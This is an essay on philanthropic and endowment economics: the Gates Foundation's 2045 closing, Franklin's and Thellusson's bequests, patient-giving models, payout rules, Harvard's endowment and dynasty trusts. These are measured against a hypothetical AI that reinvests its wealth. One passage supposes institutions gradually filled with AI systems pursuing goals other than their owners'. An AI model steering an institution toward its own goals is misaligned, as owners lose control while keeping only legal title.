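A closing date suits the foundation's aims, which are to end preventable deaths of mothers and children, free the next generation from deadly infectious diseases and help hundreds of millions of people out of poverty. These goals are enormous, but someone could in principle achieve them. Once malaria is gone, another billion dollars for malaria nets would do no good, whereas someone who wants to fill galaxies with happy people could always use more resources.

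The announced $200 billion looks low. The endowment and Gates's pledge already came to $184 billion, which could fund $10 billion a year until 2045 while earning less than 1%. With a 5% return, the same money could fund about $14.5 billion a year, or $290 billion in total. If markets do well, the foundation will have to spend much more than it announced to close on time. Its chief executive, Mark Suzman, told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that its $9 billion annual budget is now a minimum and that good returns would raise it.

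The endowment grew in the first year of the plan, even though the foundation spent heavily. The Gates Foundation Trust, which holds the money, started 2025 with $77.2 billion, earned $12.2 billion on its investments, passed $5.3 billion to the foundation and ended the year with $89.2 billion, according to its *Financial Statements*. It would have grown by more than 9% even without new gifts of cash and shares. The Gates Foundation's *Foundation Fact Sheet* puts the endowment at $92 billion in June 2026. The foundation's charitable support came to $8.47 billion in 2025, including $749 million to fight polio and $1.17 billion for running costs, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

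Most of the trust's new gifts in 2025 came from the investor Warren Buffett, who gave Berkshire Hathaway shares worth $4.6 billion, equal to about half of the foundation's present annual budget. *Buffett omits gift to Bill Gates' foundation* (Funk, 2026) reports that he stopped giving to the foundation in July 2026, when he left it out of his annual gifts after disclosures about Gates's ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Gates denies knowing about Epstein's crimes, and nobody has accused him of wrongdoing. Buffett is giving about $6 billion this year to four foundations connected to his family, and wants them to have the rest of his shares, worth over $140 billion, by the end of 2034.

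Buffett could change his mind because he had given in yearly instalments since 2006. He could not recover what he had already given, but he still controlled the rest and could send it elsewhere. A donor therefore keeps nearly all the value of a promised gift until they make it.

The foundation could keep its closing date even if it lost Buffett's gifts. If the trust's $92 billion earned about 7.5% a year, it could fund $9 billion of spending a year through 2045 without drawing on Gates's own fortune.

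Progress towards the three aims has been poor lately, mostly for reasons outside the foundation's control. In the Gates Foundation's *The road to 2045* (2026), Suzman writes that rich countries have withdrawn tens of billions of dollars of health and development funding. Deaths from HIV, tuberculosis and malaria rose in 2025, and child deaths almost certainly rose for the first time this century. The foundation has promised at least $1 billion over two years for AI tools for health workers, farmers and teachers. But *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health* (Bishop, 2026) reports Suzman as saying that efficiency gains from AI could not make up for the governments' cuts. These setbacks make spending now more urgent, but they also make it more likely that much need will remain in 2046, when the foundation will have spent all its money.

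### Franklin's 200-year loans

When Franklin died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. He took the idea from a French satire in which a thrifty man, modelled on Franklin's character Poor Richard, leaves small sums to grow for up to 500 years.

Franklin's will required each city to lend the money at 5% interest to young married tradesmen who had completed an apprenticeship. No loan could exceed £60, and borrowers had ten years to repay. Franklin calculated that each fund would reach £131,000 after a century. The city would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the other £31,000 for a second century, growing it to about £4.06 million. The city and its state would share that sum.

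At the exchange rate of Franklin's time, £1,000 was about $4,400 and the expected £4.06 million was about $18 million. By 1990 the Boston fund had nearly $5 million and the Philadelphia fund a little over $2 million. If the cities took out the share Franklin prescribed after the first century, and that money is counted in the returns, the Boston fund earned about 4.3% a year and the Philadelphia fund just under 4%. Because these returns were about one percentage point below the planned 5%, Boston ended up with just over a quarter of the expected sum and Philadelphia with just over a tenth.

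Franklin's own terms limited the funds' growth, because he fixed the interest on the loans at 5%. Factories then replaced many small workshops, which left fewer newly trained tradesmen to borrow. Some borrowers did not repay, especially in Philadelphia. Boston's managers put much of their fund with an insurance company, which paid steady interest but did little for young tradesmen. Boston ended up with more money than Philadelphia partly because its managers neglected Franklin's aim of helping these tradesmen.

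At a 7% return, $4,400 would have grown to more than $3 billion over the 200 years with no withdrawals. But no trustee in 1790 could have bought a broad fund of company shares, and few endowments avoid management fees. Gates donates investment management to his foundation's trust, whose accounts value these services at $987 million for 2025, about 1.3% of the trust's assets at the start of the year. A fund that paid fees at that rate for 200 years would end with about 7% of what it would have had without them.

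Still, both of Franklin's funds survived for two centuries, and neither city took the money for itself. But the funds are a biased sample, because people remember them for having lasted, and few have heard of the bequests that trustees stole in the first ten years.

### When a patient giver should wait

Philip Trammell made a general case for waiting to give in *Patient Philanthropy in an Impatient World* (2022). Most people are impatient, so borrowers have to pay savers interest. A giver who cares equally about people whenever they live can earn that interest without minding the delay.

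A standard formula that economists derive from Ramsey's work shows how large the advantage is. In a steadily growing economy, the return on savings is roughly

r = δ + ηg,

where δ is the typical person's impatience, g is the growth rate of incomes and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its usefulness as people get richer. Suppose that δ is 2%, g is 2% and η is 1.5. The return is then 2% + 1.5 × 2% = 5%. A dollar given to the average person does about 3% less good each year, because that person is getting richer, but the patient giver's fund grows by 5%. The good that the fund can do therefore grows by 2% a year, which is exactly the typical person's impatience.

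Suppose a giver has $1 million and can save a life for $5,000. Giving now saves 200 lives. If the giver waits and the fund earns 5% a year, compounded continuously, it reaches about $148 million after a century. If the cost of saving a life rises by 3% a year, that cost reaches about $100,000, and the fund can save roughly 1,480 people. If there is also a 1% chance each year that the fund is lost, it has only a 37% chance of lasting the century, and the expected number of lives saved falls to about 540, which is still more than giving now would save.

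Let c be the yearly rise in the cost of doing the same amount of good, and h the yearly chance of losing the fund. Waiting is better as long as

r > c + h.

A patient giver need not postpone all giving, because each year's best opportunities are usually limited. In one simple model, each 1% increase in a year's spending makes the next dollar 1% less useful. The best payout rate then equals the annual risk, h, whatever the return. With a 1% risk, the fund would pay out 1% of its assets each year. It would reinvest 80% of its income at a 5% return and about 97% at a 30% return, almost as much as a patient AI.

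One argument for giving now is that c, the annual growth in the cost of saving a life, may be higher than assumed. If the Gates Foundation and others come close to ending preventable deaths, saving a life in 2046 will cost far more than it does today. With costs rising by 6% a year instead of 3%, waiting a century would save an expected 27 lives instead of 540. The benefits of a gift can also grow. A child who survives may earn a living and raise a family, and if those benefits grow as fast as the fund, waiting gains nothing. Defenders of waiting can reply that recipients, like most people, consume much of what they gain, so the benefits rarely compound for a century. That seems right on average, but waiting does not help a child who has malaria this year.

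Other objections concern h, the yearly risk of losing the fund. Later managers may stop caring about the founder's purpose, particularly if the staff develop interests of their own. Governments may also take the money, either outright or through taxes. In 1547 the English Crown abolished the chantries, endowments that paid for prayers for the dead, and seized their property. In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have raised the tax on the largest foundations' investment income from 1.39% to 10%, though the Senate removed that part. In the example, waiting stops being worthwhile once h exceeds 2%, which means an even chance of losing the fund within about 35 years, and many institutions have fared worse than that.

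A higher return does not necessarily strengthen the case for waiting. If returns rise to 30% because everyone's income is growing extremely fast, then c rises too, and the patient giver may still gain only 2% a year. If the people the giver wants to help are left out of the growth, c stays low, and waiting ten years could multiply the help twentyfold. Trammell and Patel think poor countries would largely stop catching up with rich ones under full automation, because foreign equipment would no longer make idle workers more productive. People in poor countries who owned no capital might then be left out.

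If patient givers wait, their share of human wealth should grow. Forethought describes this as a way for altruistic values to spread without anyone being persuaded, since people who care about future generations have a reason to save more. But a patient person could just as well want statues of themselves or follow a mistaken ideology. And if people settle the most important questions soon after advanced AI arrives, patient savers, whatever their values, will have had too little time to benefit from compounding.

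### The 5% minimum

American law limits how long a private foundation can put off giving. Congress introduced a minimum payout in 1969, and private foundations must now distribute about 5% of the value of their investments each year. A foundation that falls short owes a 30% tax on the amount it failed to distribute.

Some spending that satisfies this rule retains its value. A foundation can count loans and share purchases that serve a charitable purpose, but if it later gets the money back, it has to distribute it again. It can also give to a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity whose donor recommends where the money should go. These funds have no minimum payout, so the money can stay invested for years.

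Trammell and Patel accept that foundations can largely get around the 5% minimum payout, but they think high returns would matter more. They expect returns in a fully automated economy to be many times higher than 5%, which would make the minimum "close to meaningless" unless lawmakers raised it. Foundations that spent slowly would then receive a growing share of all income.

A foundation that earns a return r and pays out 5% of its assets reinvests a share 1 − 0.05/r of its income. The table compares the foundation with a patient AI that earns the same return.

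| Return | Share of income the foundation reinvests | Foundation's growth | Time for the AI's fortune to grow 1,000-fold | What remains of the foundation's wealth relative to the AI's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 29% | 2% a year | 99 years | 0.7% |
| 30% | 83% | 25% a year | 23 years | 32% |
| 100% | 95% | 95% a year | 7 years | 71% |

Trammell and Patel are right that the rule would barely slow a foundation's growth when returns are very high. But whatever the return, the foundation would still grow five percentage points more slowly than the AI, so its wealth relative to the AI's would halve about every 14 years. The rule would make almost no difference over the few years that a very fast boom might last, but it would matter a great deal if high returns continued for a century.

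### Whether a gift is the donor's consumption

All these calculations treat grants as consumption by the foundation. Tax lawyers have argued for decades about whether gifts should count as consumption. Haig-Simons income includes whatever a person consumes, so someone who earns $100,000 and gives $10,000 to a hospital has an income of $100,000 if the gift is consumption and $90,000 if it isn't.

Simons thought that the donor should get no deduction and that the recipient should count the gift as income. Under this rule, a gift adds to society's total taxable income even though nobody has produced anything new. He accepted this because he wanted to tax people according to the resources they could control, and a donor decides where the money goes.

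The legal scholar William Andrews argued in *Personal Deductions in an Ideal Income Tax* (1972) that a tax on consumption should fall on people who use up private goods and services that others then cannot have. Someone who donates to a hospital has not done this, because other people will get the treatment, so Andrews thought the donor should be able to deduct the gift. Mark Kelman replied in *Personal Deductions Revisited* (1979) that the donor could have spent the money on anything and chose to give it away. In his view, two people who earn the same have the same opportunities, even if one would rather give money away than spend it on holidays.

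American law follows neither theory consistently. Donors can usually deduct gifts to charity, within limits, but not gifts to their children, who pay no income tax on what they receive. In effect, the law treats a gift to a child as the parent's consumption but doesn't count a gift to charity as anyone's consumption.

Kelman and Andrews were arguing about what a fair tax would be, and Kelman's point about choice is strong in that debate. Andrews's distinction is more useful for understanding shares of wealth. A donor who gives away $10,000 has $10,000 less to invest and falls behind a patient AI by that much, just as if they had spent it on a holiday. But the gift doesn't reduce what humans own as a group unless the recipients use the money up.

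### What recipients keep

Cash gifts are the easiest to trace. *The Short-Term Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers to the Poor* (2016), by the economists Johannes Haushofer and Jeremy Shapiro, compared poor households in Kenya that received payments from the charity GiveDirectly with similar households that received nothing. The payments averaged a little over $700, adjusted for local prices. Some months later, recipients owned about $300 more in assets such as livestock and furniture than the comparison households. The donors kept none of the money, but the recipients still held roughly 40 cents of each dollar as property.

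Some of that property was a better investment than the rest. A cow produces milk and calves, while a sofa mainly makes its owners more comfortable. For humanity to maintain its share of wealth, the assets would also have to earn as much as the AI's investments.

Health is harder to value because nobody can sell it. Suppose a $5,000 grant saves a two-year-old who will earn $1,500 a year between the ages of 18 and 60. At a 5% discount rate, those earnings are worth about $11,800 when the grant is made, more than twice its cost. On that measure, the grant is an excellent investment for humanity. But if the person consumes 90% of what they earn, they add only about $1,200 to the wealth that humans accumulate, or 24 cents for each dollar of the grant. At a 30% discount rate and the same wages, their lifetime earnings would be worth only about $41, because they begin 16 years after the grant.

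These sums show only that a grant can be wonderful for the recipient and still do very little to keep up with a rival that compounds at 30%. They have no bearing on whether the child is worth saving, and nearly everyone who gives to prevent malaria does so because they want children to live.

Research does not wear out with use. The Gates Foundation supported a new rotavirus vaccine that, according to Gates, helped cut the number of children who die of diarrhoea each year by 75%. Other laboratories can build on that work without depriving the first of it. This makes published knowledge about the best thing a gift can leave behind, but AI-run firms can use it too. If a discovery makes humans and AIs richer by the same proportion, the human share of wealth does not change.

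### How much billionaires give

The world's billionaires could give away far more than they do. Forethought puts their total wealth at around $16 trillion. At a 5% return after inflation, they could give away $800 billion a year without reducing their fortunes. They donate about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of that amount.

The 6% figure depends on the assumption that billionaires earn 5% on their wealth. If they earned 10%, they would be giving away about 3% of their income. Some of their donations also go to foundations that invest the money before spending it, so the 6% overstates how much leaves the world's stock of capital each year.

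Forethought uses the figure to test the optimistic argument that, because wants such as food and housing are satiable, even a weak wish to do good should take up most of a person's spending once they are rich enough. Billionaires are already rich enough by any ordinary standard but still give modestly, which Forethought considers weak evidence that people would do the same if they were much richer. The evidence does seem weak, because many donors give late; Gates, for example, would have looked ungenerous in 1995.

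People who have made fortunes from AI have promised to give much larger shares. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that all the company's co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth and that its staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars. OpenAI's commitment comes from its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, which received a stake of about 26%, then worth around $130 billion, when the company reorganised in October 2025. The foundation promised an initial $25 billion for curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI.

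The later donors keep these promises, the less giving slows the average growth of their wealth. Someone who reinvests everything for 20 years at a 30% return and then gives away 80% ends up with as much as if they had reinvested 73% of their income throughout. If they wait 40 years, the figure is 87%. If they give after five years, they end up with slightly less than they had at the start.

The founders can also give shares instead of cash, and a foundation that keeps the shares still owns part of an AI company. When it sells some to pay for vaccines, the buyer may be a person, a pension fund or a firm run by a patient AI.

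## Endowed universities

Franklin meant his funds to close after 200 years, but a university endowment has no closing date. The university invests donors' gifts and spends part of the return on teaching and research each year. In the year to June 2025, the 657 American institutions in the NACUBO-Commonfund endowment survey held $944.3 billion and spent $33.4 billion. Harvard, the richest, held about 6% of the total. The minimum payout for private foundations doesn't apply to universities, so their trustees decide how much to spend.

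### Tobin's rule

In 1974 the economist James Tobin argued that trustees are "guardians of the future against the claims of the present" (quoted in Alliance magazine) and have a duty to treat all generations equally. Under this principle, an endowment that pays for 100 professors today should be able to pay for 100 professors in a century.

The spending rate follows from this. Let the endowment earn a return R each year and pay out a share p of its value. Before any new gifts, it grows at R − p. Let g be the yearly rise in the cost of whatever it pays for. The endowment can keep buying the same amount only if it grows as fast as that cost, so R − p must equal g, and

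p = R − g.

Harvard University's *Financial Report Fiscal Year 2025* uses the same calculation. Harvard aims for a long-term return of 8%, which covers spending of about 5% and inflation of about 3%. But over half of its operating costs are pay and benefits, and pay tends to rise faster than prices in a growing economy. If Harvard's costs rose by 4.5% a year, an 8% return would cover spending of only 3.5%.

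Tobin's trustee is less patient than Trammell's giver, who keeps saving as long as waiting will do more good. The trustee wants each generation to receive the same amount, and so spends everything the endowment earns above the rise in costs. With Harvard's figures, the endowment reinvests three-eighths of its income, just enough to keep up with inflation.

Very high returns would make this difference much larger. If endowments earned 30% and costs rose by 5% a year, trustees following Tobin's rule would spend 25% of the endowment annually. Future students would lose nothing, but the endowment's wealth relative to a patient AI's would halve in about three years. Trustees who kept spending 5% would fall behind more slowly, but they would break the rule by leaving later students far more than present ones.

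### Harvard's record

Harvard's endowment grew from about $9 billion in 1996 to $68 billion in June 2026. That is about 7% a year including gifts, or a little over 4% after inflation. Tobin's rule only requires an endowment to grow as fast as costs.

Most of that growth came in good periods. The endowment lost 27.3% in the year to June 2009, according to Harvard Magazine's *Yale endowment rises modestly*. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard endowment $37.1 billion on 8.1 percent return* (2017) reports that it earned 5.7% a year over the ten years to June 2016, below the 8% Harvard had planned for. Harvard was paying out about 5% a year, so without gifts the endowment would have shrunk after inflation. Trustees who follow Tobin's formula exactly can still leave too little for later generations if they expect too high a return.

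Returns since then have been much better. *Harvard Endowment Soars to $68 Billion After 27 Percent Return* (Blonigen and Lee, 2026) reports an average of 11.4% a year over the nine years to June 2026.

| Year to June | Return | Spent | Spending as a share of starting value | Endowment at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.9% | $2.2 billion | 4.3% | $50.7 billion |
| 2024 | 9.6% | $2.4 billion | 4.7% | $53.2 billion |
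| 2025 | 11.9% | $2.5 billion | 4.7% | $56.9 billion |
| 2026 | 27.1% | $2.6 billion | 4.6% | $68.0 billion |

Harvard keeps its spending steady because it can't easily hire and dismiss professors as markets move. So it spent more than its endowment earned in 2023, but reinvested about 83% of the endowment's income in 2026. Harvard's spending rule is cautious, but it took a very good year to bring its reinvestment rate close to that of a patient AI.

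Gifts matter most to an endowment when investment returns are ordinary. In 2023 Harvard's endowment gained $1.3 billion from investments and $561 million from gifts, according to Harvard Magazine's *A Smaller Surplus—and Endowment Returns Turn Positive* (2023). In 2024 it gained $4.5 billion from investments and $368 million from gifts, according to the magazine's *Harvard’s Finances in a Challenging Year* (2024). Spending over the two years left $1.2 billion of the investment gains, not much more than the $0.9 billion that donors added. An AI-run firm has no alumni to add to its capital, although alumni gifts only move wealth from one group of humans to another.

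### Whether larger endowments earn more

Piketty found that larger American university endowments earned higher returns from 1980 to 2010. After inflation and management costs, endowments under $100 million earned about 6% a year, while those of Harvard, Yale and Princeton earned about 10%. Over 30 years, a dollar in the richest endowments would have grown to roughly three times as much as a dollar in the smallest. As Trammell and Patel summarise his explanation, larger funds can hire better managers and choose from a wider range of investments.

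Recent results support him only in part. In the year to June 2025, endowments under $200 million had almost the same median return as those over $3 billion, according to Cambridge Associates' *Fiscal Year 2025 College and University Investment Pool Returns*. The following year, the rich universities did much better. *Columbia endowment grows to $17.9 billion, trailing Ivy League peers* (Cosgrove, 2026) reports an average return of 22.1% for the Ivy League. The median for all endowments was 16.2%, according to *Endowment reaches record $3.6 billion after 26 percent return* (The Bowdoin Orient, 2026).

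Much of that lead came from SpaceX. Institutional Investor's *Elite Universities Boast Double-Digit Returns, But the Gains Aren’t Spread Equally* reports that Stanford earned 31.7% and the University of Pennsylvania 27.4%, and that a research firm attributed roughly half of each return to SpaceX. Without it, they would have earned about 16% and 14%, close to the median. MIT, with a $29.2 billion endowment, earned only 10.3%.

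SpaceX was a private company until June 2026, so early investors needed the kind of access that Piketty thought large funds had. That access may become more valuable. Trammell and Patel note that private firms now hold 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000.

Large endowments have also earned less than they could have by tracking market indexes. In the ten years to June 2020, the best performer in Charles Skorina & Company's *Endowment Performance 2020* (2021) was Bowdoin College, with only $1.8 billion. It earned 11.6% a year, more than MIT, Yale and Princeton, but the S&P 500 index of large American companies returned 14%. More recently, a University of California fund that tracks stock and bond indexes averaged 15% a year over three years, while Yale averaged about 6%, according to Bloomberg's *Yale’s Endowment Model Falters at Tough Moment for Universities* (2026).

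Size therefore seems to help occasionally, when a large fund invests early in the right private company. It is not the steady advantage that Piketty's figures suggest.

### The endowment tax

Congress first taxed the investment income of rich private universities in 2017, at 1.4%. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 replaced the single rate with three, which depend on endowment per student. The new rates apply to private universities with at least 3,000 tuition-paying students, for tax years that start after 2025.

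| Endowment per student | Tax on net investment income |
|---|---|
| $500,000 to $750,000 | 1.4% |
| $750,000 to $2 million | 4% |
| Over $2 million | 8% |

Harvard has about 24,500 students and an endowment of roughly $2.8 million per student, so it pays an 8% tax on its investment income. If the endowment returns 8%, the tax takes 0.64 percentage points and leaves 7.36%. Under Tobin's rule, the spending rate would then fall from 5% to about 4.4%, which is about $435 million less a year on a $68 billion endowment.

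Harvard expects to pay less than that, about $300 million a year, because the tax applies to gains only when the university sells an investment. It has also recorded a $1.9 billion liability, mostly for future tax on unrealized gains. To cover the first year's bill, it froze the endowment's contribution to its budget, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Stabilizes Finances With Strong Endowment Returns, Philanthropy* (2026). Current students and staff are therefore paying for much of the tax, and the endowment can keep growing.

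The tax moves money from a university to a government, so it lowers humans' combined share of wealth only if the government consumes more of the money than Harvard would have.

### What a university's spending leaves behind

Harvard's donors have earmarked 22% of the endowment for professorships, 19% for scholarships and other student support, and 6% for research. These categories don't separate spending that has lasting results from spending that doesn't, because one professor's salary may pay for a student's skills, a published discovery, some prestige for the university, and a lecture that the audience enjoys and forgets.

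Suppose that $100 of a university's spending divides as follows. The research figure is close to Harvard's actual share, and the others are guesses.

| What the money buys | Amount | Who holds what is left | Kept by the university | Kept by humans as a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students' skills | $40 | Graduates | Nothing | $20 |
| Published research | $20 | Anyone who can use it | Nothing | No gain in share |
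| Standing | $15 | The university | $7.50 | Nothing |
| Meals, sport and pleasant surroundings | $25 | Nobody | Nothing | Nothing |

The table assumes that the skills are worth half their cost, which might be too low today and too high under full automation. It counts no gain from published research, because AI-run firms can use the research too.

A university's standing is an asset because it attracts students, staff and donors. Harvard received more than $1.5 billion in gifts in 2026, and it would surely have received less without its standing. But standing is mostly relative. If Harvard and Yale both pay more to attract famous professors, neither gains much on the other, and humanity gains nothing from the contest.

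On these figures, the university's spending has a retained value of 0.075 for the university and 0.2 for humanity. If an endowment reinvests 37.5% of its income and spends the rest, its effective reinvestment rate is 42% for the university (0.375 + 0.625 × 0.075) and 50% for humanity, both far below a patient AI's rate.

Buildings and land retain more of their value. In Allston, across the river from its main campus, Harvard leased land to a developer, who built a research campus there. Harvard still owns the land, though not the buildings, and can choose another use for it when the lease ends.

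Harvard can use less than 5% of the money in its endowment for anything it likes. The endowment consists of about 15,000 separate funds, and donors have restricted 80% of them to particular purposes. Its managers can move all the money from one investment to another, but they can't redirect most of what it earns to other purposes. In 2026 the endowment grew by $11.1 billion while the university cut its workforce and ran a deficit of about $80 million in its unrestricted funds.

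### How hiring changes an institution's purpose

Donors impose these restrictions partly because they don't trust later managers to share their aims. This distrust may be justified. Christiano argued in 2013 that a founder who wants an organisation to last and grow has to hire people who strongly influence what it does, so its purpose drifts over time towards the values of whoever is available to hire. Parents face a similar problem, since their heirs may not share their aims.

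A simple model gives an idea of the speed. Suppose that everyone at a new institution shares the founder's purpose, that a tenth of the staff leave each year, and that only 20% of the people who replace them share it. After t years, the share of staff who hold the founder's purpose is

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9^t,

which is 48% after ten years and 30% after twenty. If the institution also increases its staff by 5% a year, the share falls to 37% after ten years, because newcomers outnumber the original staff sooner. Growth makes an institution more powerful and less like its founder.

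A founder can slow the drift by hiring only believers, but then has fewer able people to choose from. Written rules help too, although the staff interpret them.

Harvard's purpose has changed a great deal. The Massachusetts colonists founded it in 1636 largely to educate ministers for their churches. In June 2025 the Divinity School's share of the endowment was $893 million, or 1.6%. Hiring can't explain all of this change, because later donors gave most of the money and chose its purposes. The founders also wanted to advance learning in general, so they might have approved of the physics department.

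That possibility matters when we ask whose influence the endowment represents. If a founder wanted one fixed thing, such as trained ministers, money now spent on something else has kept no value for that founder. If the founder wanted later people to work out what was worth doing, they intended some change in how the money is used. Such changes still count as the founder's influence if they came from better arguments or new knowledge that the founder would have accepted, but not if the staff simply came to prefer their own comfort.

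An endowment counts toward humanity's share of wealth regardless of which people's purposes it serves. Harvard's $68 billion counts whether Puritans or physicists run the university. An endowment can therefore stop serving its founder's purposes entirely without any loss to humans as a group.

Christiano pointed out that machine intelligence could let each generation choose the next one's values directly, so an AI-run firm might expand by copying itself with very little drift in its values. A founder could also benefit by leaving a university to an AI that reliably followed the founder's wishes. But if trustees gradually filled a university with AI systems whose goals differed from theirs, its purpose would drift towards the AI systems' goals. The trustees might still legally own the endowment long after they had stopped deciding its purpose.

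## Fortunes left to descendants

When the London merchant banker Peter Thellusson died in 1797, he left most of his fortune to descendants who did not yet exist. The Scottish Law Commission's *Discussion Paper on Accumulation of Income and Lifetime of Private Trusts* (2010) describes the will. Thellusson left his widow over £2,000 a year, each daughter £12,000, and each son £7,600 on top of what he had already given them. He told his trustees to spend all the income from the remaining fortune, about £600,000, on land until his three sons and six grandsons had all died. Two of the grandsons were twins still in the womb. The trustees would then divide everything into three parts, one for the eldest male descendant of each son.

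The fund's potential size alarmed people. A calculation in one court report showed that it would exceed £19 million if it earned 5% and the last of the nine lived another 70 years. *The Lurking Rule Against Accumulations of Income* (Sitkoff, 2005) cites an estimate of up to £38.4 million.

Thellusson's family went to court within nine months of his death. The Lord Chancellor, Lord Loughborough, called the will "unkind" and "illiberal" but ruled in 1799 that it was legal, and the House of Lords agreed in 1805. By then Loughborough had persuaded Parliament to pass the Accumulations Act 1800, which stopped others from copying Thellusson. A person could now order trustees to accumulate income only for one of four periods:

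- the person's own lifetime
- 21 years after their death
- the childhood of anyone alive or in the womb when they died
- the childhood of anyone who would have received the income if they had been an adult

The Act did not apply to Thellusson's own trust, which ran until the last grandson died in 1856. In 1859, after a final lawsuit over who the heirs were, little more than £500,000 was left. The family had fought over the will for about 60 years, at a cost of roughly £150,000.

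Those legal costs explain only part of the shortfall. In 1831 a later Lord Chancellor said the estate had brought in nearly £20,000 a year when Thellusson died, about 3.3% of £600,000 and well below the 5% people had feared. Even at that rate, the fund would have reached about £4 million by 1856 if the trustees had reinvested all its income. The Court of Chancery supervised the trust closely, and the administration seems to account for much of the remaining shortfall. Although the trust was set up to save its income, it grew no more than the fortune of a family that had spent all its income.

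### Perpetuities and dynasty trusts

Thellusson's will was legal because it obeyed the rule against perpetuities, which English judges had developed since the 1680s. Under this rule, ownership of a gift must become certain no later than 21 years after the death of someone who was alive when the donor made it. People could therefore provide for relatives they knew and for the next generation until it came of age, but no further. Thellusson stretched this limit by tying his will to the lives of nine people, several of them very young.

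Britain has since loosened both of its limits. England dropped its restriction on accumulation for most new private trusts in 2010 and now generally gives them 125 years under the rule against perpetuities. Scotland has also abolished its restriction on accumulation.

Some American states have gone further. By 2005, according to Sitkoff, twenty had abolished the rule against perpetuities for trusts or weakened it so much that a trust could last for centuries. They mainly wanted business for local banks and lawyers, and he estimates that they had attracted about $100 billion by 2003. Elsewhere, courts could still be strict, and one in Texas rejected a plan to let money grow for 346 years and then give every American adult a million dollars.

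These long-lived family trusts, often called dynasty trusts, are popular because of a tax exemption that Congress created in 1986. Federal tax can take 40% of a large fortune each time it passes to a new generation, but each person can now put up to $15 million into a trust that stays exempt for as long as it lasts. If a generation lasts 30 years, a fortune taxed three times in 90 years would end up 22% as large as one kept in an exempt trust. Avoiding the tax adds about 1.7 percentage points to annual growth.

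Trusts have their own costs. Sitkoff reports that one Chicago trust company charged $28,500 a year, or 0.95%, to manage $3 million. After 90 years, fees at that rate would leave a fund with 42% of what it would otherwise have had. Trusts also pay a higher rate of income tax than most people on any income they don't distribute.

The typical dynasty trust is less strict than Thellusson's because it allows the trustee to accumulate income without requiring it. Heirs can press for payments and go to court if they think the trustee has refused unreasonably. Sitkoff doubts that such trusts will build enormous fortunes. He endorses the argument that letting trusts accumulate would concentrate wealth only if trustees could beat all other investors, which they cannot do consistently.

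That argument omits how much other owners consume. Suppose that a trust earns 5%, loses one percentage point to fees and reinvests the rest, while a family with an equal fortune earns 5% and consumes half of that return. The trust grows at 4% a year and the family's fortune at 2.5%. After a century the trust is about 4.5 times as large, although its return after fees was lower. A trust therefore needs only ordinary returns to increase its share of wealth, provided that nobody can make it spend.

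### Two models of a bequest

Whether a family saves like Thellusson's trust was meant to depends partly on why parents leave money at all. Barro (1974), in *Are Government Bonds Net Wealth?*, considered parents who care about their children's welfare. Let u(c₀) be the satisfaction that parents get from their own consumption, and let β be the weight they put on their children's total welfare, U₁. The parents' welfare is then

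U₀ = u(c₀) + βU₁.

The children's welfare includes that of their own children, and so on. Substituting each generation's welfare into the one before gives

U₀ = u(c₀) + βu(c₁) + β²u(c₂) + …

The same formula would describe a single person who lived forever and discounted each 30-year period by β, so the family plans like that person even though each member dies. Barro used this to argue that government borrowing might not make people feel richer. If the state borrows to give parents money and taxes their children to repay it, the parents can leave the children more. The argument requires an unbroken chain of transfers between generations, so it fails if one generation would leave nothing whether or not the state borrowed.

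Living forever does not make a saver patient. Parents who care half as much about their children's welfare as about their own have a β of 0.5, which amounts to discounting the future by about 2.3% a year. The share of income that such a family reinvests follows from the formula used earlier for patient givers, r = δ + ηg. If the family lives entirely on capital, its wealth and consumption both grow at g = (r − δ)/η, so it reinvests a share

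g/r = (r − δ)/(ηr).

With η at 1.5 and δ at 2.3%, the family reinvests 36% of its income when the return is 5% and 62% when the return is 30%. Even parents who valued their children's welfare as much as their own would reinvest only 67%. Because their descendants would be much richer, an extra dollar would do more good if the parents spent it on themselves. A patient AI that could use every extra dollar equally well toward its goal would not have this reason to consume early, and neither would a family with such a goal.

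A parent might instead enjoy giving itself, a motive economists call joy of giving or warm glow. Abel and Warshawsky's *Specification of the Joy of Giving* analyses a model in which the satisfaction from a bequest depends only on its size. Such a parent gets the same pleasure from leaving $1 million whether the heir is poor or rich, and whether the heir will invest the money or gamble it away. This motive resembles the wealth term in Carroll's model, except that the pleasure comes from what the parent passes on.

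As with gifts to charity, humans as a group lose nothing from a bequest until the recipient uses the money up, whatever the donor's motive. This is true even of a bequest that looks like consumption because the parent made it for the feeling it gives them.

The motive for leaving a fortune matters more after the parent dies. In Barro's model, parents save partly for their great-grandchildren, and each generation continues the same plan. Parents who enjoy giving don't plan beyond their own death, and their heirs make their own decisions about how much to save. The two kinds of parent are hard to tell apart by the amounts they leave. Abel and Warshawsky show that the joy-of-giving formula can represent altruism in simplified form, and argue that the desire to give may be many times stronger than economists had assumed.

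### How much people mean to leave

Some bequests are unintended. A retired woman who might live to 100 has to keep enough money to last that long, and if she dies at 80, her heirs receive what she was saving for herself.

Kopczuk and Lupton (2007), in *To Leave or Not to Leave*, tried to separate accidental bequests from deliberate ones. They used an American survey of single, retired people, nearly all aged 70 or over, and compared spending among people with similar wealth, income and life expectancy. Some spent much less than they would have if they were saving only for their own old age. Kopczuk and Lupton inferred from people's spending who wanted to leave a bequest, whereas earlier research had assumed that parents did and childless people did not.

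They estimate that about three-quarters of the group wanted to leave a bequest, and that these people spent about 25% less as a result. Parents were only somewhat more likely to have this motive than childless people (79% against 63%). The group would bequeath 78% of its wealth, and the desire to leave a bequest accounted for 53% of that. So out of every $100 they owned, people in the group would leave about $41 on purpose and $37 by accident, and spend the other $22.

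Kopczuk and Lupton cannot fully distinguish a wish to leave money from a wish to keep it for status or for medical bills. They did test the medical explanation in several ways. For example, people with private health insurance had less need to save for treatment but were no less likely to spend as if they wanted to leave a bequest. The study's sample is also a poor guide to billionaires, since its average wealth in 1995 was about $182,000.

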